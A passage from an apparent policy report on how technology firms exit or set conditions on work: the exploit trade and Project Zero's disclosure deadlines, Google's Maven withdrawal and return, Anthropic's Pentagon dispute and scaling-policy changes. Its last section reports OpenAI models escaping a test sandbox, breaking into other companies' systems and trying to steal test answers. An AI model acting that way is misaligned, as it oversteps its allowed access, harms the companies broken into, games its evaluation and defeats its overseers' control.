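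The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 155 technology companies, also stays out of the trade. Its founding principles include "no offense," and it commented on the code for governments before the code's adoption (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2025). The coalition's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that any country that signed the code has changed how it handles hacking tools. The coalition has an interest in strict rules because many of its members' products are targets of those tools, but the code includes no way to hold a government to its promises.

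The measures with real force came from elsewhere. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO. In 2025 a federal judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had sued over an attack on about 1,400 of them. It had found the attack while defending its own product, and Citizen Lab had helped identify the victims.

### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

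Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers formed in 2014, looks for zero-day flaws in widely used software, as the people who sold to Netragard did. But it reports each flaw to the software's maker for free and sets a deadline for fixing it.

The maker normally has 90 days to release a fix. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that people can install the update. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes on day 90, though a maker that is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker has only seven days to fix it instead of 90.

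The deadline matters because a software maker has less reason to hurry to fix a flaw it can keep secret. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's center for coordinating reports of flaws, had already adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero applied its own deadline publicly to the largest software companies, including Google. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft had scheduled a fix, and Microsoft protested that this put customers at risk. Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension the next month, so the companies it was pressing also influenced its rule.

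Software makers have become faster at fixing flaws. Project Zero found in 2022 that they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. They had fixed more than 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. Linux developers averaged 25 days over that period, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

The figures cover only flaws that Project Zero found itself. Software makers may fix these faster than flaws reported by unknown researchers, because they know Google will publish. Makers were also improving their update systems for other reasons. Still, almost all of them now meet a deadline that no law imposes, and many other researchers also set a 90-day deadline. This is a clearer change in practice than anything that followed Netragard's exit.

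In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier announcements. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now publishes the software maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but still withholds the technical details. The change addresses a delay that the original deadline didn't cover. When the maker of a component fixes a flaw, phone owners remain exposed until the phone's manufacturer adds the fix to its own software. With early notice, manufacturers know that a fix is coming, and the public can see how long they take to add it. Attackers may also learn where to look, but a product's name alone gives them little help.

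### Offensive skill without the trade

Google's Project Zero researchers have kept up with the companies that sell exploits. In 2021 Citizen Lab captured an NSO exploit for iPhones and shared it with Project Zero, which worked out how it operated and called it one of the most technically sophisticated it had seen. Another Google team was tracking about 40 spyware vendors by February 2024 and published its findings on the day the Pall Mall Process began. So a company can follow this field closely without selling exploits or spyware, as long as it keeps doing the research.

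Netragard also kept some of its offensive skill, because penetration testers break into systems for a living. NCC Group and MDSec do similar work, and both attended the London conference, so leaving the exploit trade can't by itself explain Netragard's absence. It was a small company with a damaged reputation, and it may never have tried to attend. Google's presence is equally weak evidence that defensive research gets a company invited, since governments would probably invite a company of Google's size anyway. Moussouris is a better example, because Luta Security was small too, but she had the knowledge the delegation lacked and a record of getting flaws fixed.

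Defenders can take a captured exploit apart, but they know less about the commercial side because they don't see the contracts, the prices or the promises a buyer made. Rule-writers who want to regulate brokers need this information, and apart from leaks, they can get it only from people who are or were in the business. A former broker might be more candid than a current one, who has sales to protect.

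AI could change who has the technical skill to find software flaws. If it can find flaws that once took a specialist months, rule-writers will depend less on the few people who could find them by hand. AI was a main topic at the November 2026 conference, seven months after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability.

Defenders have had the least success with governments that buy exploits. Project Zero can press Microsoft or Apple because it can publish a flaw they would like to keep quiet, but it has no such power over an intelligence agency that has bought a flaw Google hasn't found. The Pall Mall code suggests that governments define a process for deciding what to do with the flaws they discover, but it doesn't require them to tell the software's maker, by a deadline or at all.

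## Google leaves military AI and returns

Governments write the rules on military AI and are also its main customers, as they are with hacking tools. A company that wants to limit how an army uses its software therefore has to get that army to agree. Google gave up a Pentagon project in 2018 after its staff protested, and promised not to build AI weapons. It deleted the promise in 2025 and has since agreed to supply the US military's classified networks. Anthropic worked for the military on condition that two uses stayed off limits, and the Pentagon expelled it in 2026 after it refused to lift those limits.

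### Project Maven and the staff protest

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The program, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team according to Digital Trends, used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google, a subcontractor, said its software only flagged images for people to review. But finding a vehicle can be the first step in attacking it, and many Google employees didn't accept this defense.

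Google's role in the Pentagon AI project became public in March 2018, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported that more than 3,100 had signed by April 4, including dozens of senior engineers. Nearly 4,000 had signed by mid-May, or about one in twenty employees. About a dozen people resigned, which Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand outside AI researchers signed a letter of support, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

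About two weeks after news of the resignations, Google said it would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019 (Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*). On June 7 it published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

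The pledge was narrower than the employees' demand. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The pledge may not even have covered Maven, since a company could argue that software that labels drone video is mainly for analyzing it. Google's managers had defended the project until their staff rebelled, so the company's partial exit is good evidence of what its engineers believed but weak evidence of its executives' views.

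### Who took over the work

The Pentagon had little trouble replacing Google. The defense start-up Anduril was working on Maven by early 2019, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the project that year. Microsoft and Amazon also got subcontracts. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for a system developed from Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion.

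This strongly supports the premise that someone else will do the work. The replacements had made no promise like Google's, and Palantir's chief executive publicly criticized Google for leaving. It is harder to judge whether the replacements were less careful with the software, because the Pentagon sets the rules for its use and keeps most of the details secret.

In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The Pentagon later canceled that contract and, in December 2022, divided its replacement among four companies, including Google. Google therefore had a share of the business well before it gave up its pledge.

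### Whether Google fell behind

Google lost experience of military work but seems to have kept the underlying technical skill. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

Cohen and Levinthal's lockout theory applies to organizations that stop investing in a field, but Google never stopped investing in AI. It kept developing image recognition and language models for its ordinary customers, and much of what it learned was also useful to the Pentagon. A company that gave up something with no civilian use, such as warhead design, would have found it much harder to return.

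Google was late to offer its model for classified work. US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a clearance for classified work. Google did not agree to put Gemini on classified networks until April 2026. The delay gave it less time with military users, who can best show a developer where its model fails in their work.

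### Seats on the Defense Innovation Board

About a month after Google announced that it would leave Maven, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board is a panel of outside advisers, most of whom at the time came from technology companies, universities and research institutes. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's executive chairman when the company withheld face search. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, was also a member.

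Both had joined the board in 2016, before Maven existed, and both were still on it when it approved the principles in October 2019. Schmidt had left the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that June but was still a technical adviser. He also chaired a new commission that Congress had created to advise on AI and national security. Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business, became a member of that commission after the Maven decision.

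But they can't have been representing the view that had made Google leave. Schmidt wanted the military to use much more AI. Google's senior lawyer, Kent Walker, said in November 2019 that the Maven decision concerned a single contract and that the company wanted to do more for the Pentagon. The employees who had forced the decision had no seat on either body, although anyone could comment at the board's public sessions.

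The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. Under them, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff should understand how a system works and be able to audit it, and "governable" means that they should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't prohibit any use of AI, including its use in the weapons Google had renounced.

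The protest probably helped bring about these principles. The Pentagon had just seen that engineers could make a supplier withdraw, and publishing principles was a way to reassure them. If so, the employees had some influence on the Pentagon, though more on its decision to write principles than on their content. Google also lost some credibility with the military. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the country's highest-ranking officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

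### Whether other companies made the same promise

Google's largest rivals did not follow it. In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that his company would keep selling to the military, because withdrawing would reduce its chance to take part in the debate over responsible use. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

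Some AI developers later adopted restrictions of their own. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024, and Meta barred military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for US agencies. Google's example may have made such restrictions seem normal, but each company could also have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Both companies relaxed their restrictions within about a year of each other, as they began to see the military as a customer.

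### Google's return

Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. It said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

In late April 2026, news broke that Google had agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the agreement states that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan, however, that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google can't veto how the military uses the model and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called the deal "shameful" and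 said he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the agreement when word of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. Google told its staff that it was proud to work with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that after 2018 Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had used for organizing.

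By June the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September it was beginning to deploy models adapted for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and all four AI companies, based on contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

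Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. It was company policy, so executives could delete it without asking anyone, and no outsider could sue to enforce it. It also depended on the employees who had forced the company to adopt it, and by 2025 they had much less power. Clearview, by contrast, is still bound by the Illinois settlement that limits whom it can sell to. An exit is likely to last longer if somebody outside the company can enforce it or if returning would be expensive, and neither was true of Google.

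### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic argues that careful developers should stay at the frontier of AI, and it applied similar reasoning to military work. The order of events in its dispute with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because both sides had to submit their emails and memos in court. Most of the account below comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

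Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only promises in a contract, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years, gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised the product.

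In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

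On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The order appeared in his memo's section on the meaning of "responsible AI," under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Hegseth evidently felt free to reinterpret the ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted six years before under an earlier secretary.

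Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

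The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

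### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two purposes Anthropic prohibits, so on this view the dispute was about who decides. Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but that other vendors would never have a veto.

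Officials also gave practical reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic replied that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

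Michael also said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If they did propose that, it was a bad way to manage a limit on weapons, because a commander can't wait for a software company's permission. Claude had also refused some requests from government users. In the incident that officials cited most, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

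The argument about democratic control is strong, and Anthropic accepted much of it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But "lawful" covers a lot where legislators haven't acted. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyze it, which in practice would be mass surveillance of Americans. A company that declines to help isn't overruling Congress, because Congress hasn't decided the question.

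None of this required a designation. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

The law at issue in California covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that Anthropic couldn't access a model after delivering it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust the company, and it rested largely on Anthropic's criticism of them in the press. She concluded that officials had violated the First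 Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to boycott the company.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that motives were irrelevant under this definition. Anthropic has no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. The majority said the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon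 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage," and thought it covered only deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The courts disagree about why the government acted. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, while Lin found that officials were retaliating for its public criticism. Both explanations are probably partly right. Without the refusal, the Pentagon would have had no reason to end the relationship, but the refusal alone doesn't explain why the president called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" or why Hegseth tried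 to cut it off from customers that had nothing to do with the military.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would likely appeal the California decision too.

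For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In September, officials planned to finish moving classified work to other models by October. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it for other customers.

### What the other companies accepted

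Other suppliers were ready to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion, although it had said publicly it supported the same two limits. xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also accepted terms that allow any lawful use.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's did not. OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses may undermine the guarantee. OpenAI's deal caused a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for an agreement that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

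Anthropic's refusal probably had some effect here. It led journalists and employees to judge every later contract by how it handled two specific uses, and even Google's permissive agreement mentions both. OpenAI had a reason to improve its terms because customers could compare them with Anthropic's. But the refusal influenced only the wording of contracts, and the general rule became the one Hegseth wanted.

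### Whether conditions gained more than leaving did

For about two years, Anthropic had a contract in which the Pentagon accepted limits on two uses of AI. Google got no such limits by leaving Maven. Its pledge restricted only its own work, and after it left, it had no say over what Palantir built or how the military used it.

However, the limits covered only one company's model, and nobody outside the military could check whether users obeyed them. The Pentagon says it didn't want to use Claude for either purpose, so the limits may not have changed what it did. They ended once the Pentagon insisted on its own terms. Anthropic temporarily gained more say by staying with conditions than Google did by leaving.

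Anthropic also stood to lose more than Google had. Google gave up one contract and a chance at another, and the government didn't punish it. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures against it, if all took effect, could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. Much of the difference comes from who was in office, but the Pentagon also depended far more on Claude in 2026 than it had on Google's drone software in 2018.

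That dependence gave Anthropic some protection. In April, a month after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Officials kept consulting Anthropic about cybersecurity because it had a capability they wanted, much as the argument for staying predicts, but they did not give it back any say over weapons or surveillance.

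The companies would have had far more power together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the two limits in February, Hegseth couldn't have told Amodei that he had plenty of other vendors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity, and their employers didn't sign it.

The appeals court's ruling makes a joint refusal less likely. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a supplier that tries to set conditions could lose much more than the contract, while one that never sells to the military runs little of that risk.

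## Whether a frontier AI lab would lose influence by pausing

Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability), lost its military business because it wouldn't drop two conditions, but it kept training more capable models throughout the dispute. Since 2023 it has argued that making AI safe requires work on the most capable models, so some of the companies that build them should be careful ones.

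No frontier lab is known to have stopped this work completely because of its dangers, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of it for a few weeks in 2026. Those pauses give some evidence of how rivals react, though they were too short to show what would happen to a lab that stopped for years. Anthropic's record also gives some idea of what a lab can gain by continuing the work.

### Anthropic's original argument

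Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) predicted that AI would keep improving quickly as developers used more computing power, and warned that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. It argued for studying the problem on the largest models because the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. It also said that some safety methods worked only on large models, and that researchers needed to see how those methods changed as models grew. Buying access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, it argued, because researchers have to examine a model's internal workings and retrain it.

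Anthropic also expected frontier work to make its warnings more convincing. It thought that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, only people using large models could produce compelling evidence of this. In the worst case, where nobody could make powerful AI safe, its job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm." It admitted that safety research on large models could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

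*The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic about what AI safety will require, likewise treats falling behind as a threat to safety work. A lab could fall behind by running short of computing power, botching a major training run or missing an important change in methods.

### The promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic (2023) turned these views into a Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on those used in biology laboratories. Anthropic placed its models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show some ability to operate on its own. Higher levels required stronger security and testing. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew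 its protections.

According to a footnote in Anthropic's policy, even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. When Anthropic announced the policy, it hoped other labs would adopt it and start a "race to the top," in which a company had to solve safety problems before it could build its next model.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 without the general promise to pause. Anthropic now argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

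Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will then delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. So it has promised to wait only when it can do so without losing its lead, or when it would otherwise be the least careful of the leading labs. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July and keeps an appendix of commitments about competitors.

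Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change in an accompanying post. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. More capable models would also need some protections that no single company could provide on its own. The research organization RAND had found that security against the most capable governments' hackers was "currently not possible."

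According to thezvi's critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, so it didn't break a binding commitment. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would seriously hurt the lab, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected to reach that point. The promise lasted two years and five months, less than half as long as Google's promise not to build AI weapons.

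### The June 2026 essay

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on June 4, 2026, applies the argument to AI that does AI research. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. The essay warns that AI might eventually design its own successors, which would make it easier for people to lose control of it.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. They expected Anthropic to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that doing so "accomplishes much less." It would change which lab led without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

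The conditions proposed for a joint pause are demanding. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries took decades to build verification systems for nuclear missiles, and a company can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

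### Which premises can be checked

Put together, the documents support an argument with four premises:

1. If a careful lab pauses, its rivals will continue, and some of them are less careful.
2. The paused lab will soon fall behind.
3. Once it is behind, it will do less useful safety research and have less influence over other labs and governments.
4. A lab that stays at the frontier will use its influence to make the rules stricter.

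Anyone can estimate how fast a paused lab would fall behind, given assumptions about the pace of progress. Outsiders can also check how Anthropic uses its influence by reading the laws it proposes. It is harder to know how rivals would respond to a long pause, because nobody has tried one. The most uncertain question is how much influence a lab would lose by falling behind. Researchers can study Anthropic's record to see what influence it gained at the frontier, but they have no comparison case because no lab has left the frontier over safety.

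### What Anthropic has gained by staying

Anthropic's best evidence of influence is that others copied its policy. Anthropic noted in its 2026 post that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of September 2023. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that no rival promised as openly to pause. But *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk, its highest, until it had better controls.

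The idea for these policies came from outside the frontier labs. Anthropic credited it to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested AI models and is now called METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted such policies without Anthropic's example. But they had a harder time arguing that the policies were impractical once a competitor was following one, and only another AI company could have had that effect.

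Some governments have since made part of the practice compulsory. California's SB 53 (which Anthropic publicly supported), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, agrees that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for these laws. So Anthropic probably did influence a safety norm, but the practice of writing and publishing a plan spread much more than the promise to pause, which Anthropic itself has now dropped.

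Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, this mostly didn't happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer study in a real laboratory, but more powerful models were available before it ended. Three years of frontier work had not produced compelling evidence about biological weapons, which weakens one of the company's original reasons for staying at the frontier.

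The labs' employees have some influence of their own. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them published the statement "Pacing the Frontier," according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They complained that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration," as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

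Anthropic had published much the same position eight weeks earlier. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A serious accident at OpenAI had also alarmed the industry a week before.

The petition got attention because its signers worked for rival companies at the frontier, which supports the argument for staying. But they gave up very little by signing. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one. A joint slowdown would also set each leading lab back much less than pausing alone, because they would all keep their relative positions.

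### The leaked bill and the business motive

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the organizations that evaluate models would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic counts state laws among its policy successes. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten.

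The leak is evidence against the premise that a careful lab uses its influence to make rules stricter. It isn't conclusive, because a weaker bill with industry support may be more likely to pass than a strict one. The same doubt applies to the facial recognition law that Microsoft supported in Washington State.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organizations they license, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, and a way to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His proposal on licensing is stricter than the leaked draft. Critics may have changed the company's position, which would mean that people without a frontier lab influenced a lab that had stayed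 at the frontier. Or Amodei may have been asking in public for more than Anthropic expected to get from Congress.

Some observers see a business motive in Anthropic's warnings. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before the June essay. Fortune (2026) valued the company at almost $1 trillion at the time. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised a record $81 billion.

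A warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control is also a claim that it is very powerful, which could attract investors. A joint slowdown might also protect the leading labs from challengers. But a company that only wanted to sell shares would have had good reason not to suggest that governments might need to stop its main business. The timing doesn't establish Anthropic's motives, but it gives listeners a reason to discount the warning.

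### The models Anthropic held back

Anthropic has twice built an important model and withheld it from the public. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained this decision in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and companies had begun racing to sell chatbots. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

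This restraint had no visible effect on other companies, and neither did Google's decision to withhold face search. Anthropic was still one of the field's leaders by 2026. But it kept doing frontier research throughout, so its experience is a poor guide to how much influence a lab would lose by halting that research.

The second case had far more effect. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could repair their software. Anthropic said the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks.

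Axios reported that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. That summer Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan writes that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In Germany, Claudia Plattner, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, responded to Mythos by calling for a national AI safety institute.

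This is the strongest evidence that a frontier lab's restraint can change what others do. Within four months, the US government was deciding when and to whom two rival labs could release their best models. But Anthropic had little control over the result. Officials acted with few published rules and restricted Anthropic's own products first.

Anthropic had this influence because it had built the model. If it had paused in 2025, it would have had no such tool to show officials and nothing to offer the companies whose software needed repair. Officials would probably have been similarly shocked anyway, since OpenAI had a comparable model by the summer. Anthropic's restraint mattered mainly because it gave software makers some time to fix flaws before the public could use such a model. But the company had to create a dangerous hacking tool to produce this evidence, the trade-off it had described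 in 2023.

### The partial pauses of 2026

The accident that preceded the employees' petition happened at OpenAI. On July 21 the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test of hacking skill.

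OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. In mid-August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run, according to *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (eWEEK, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

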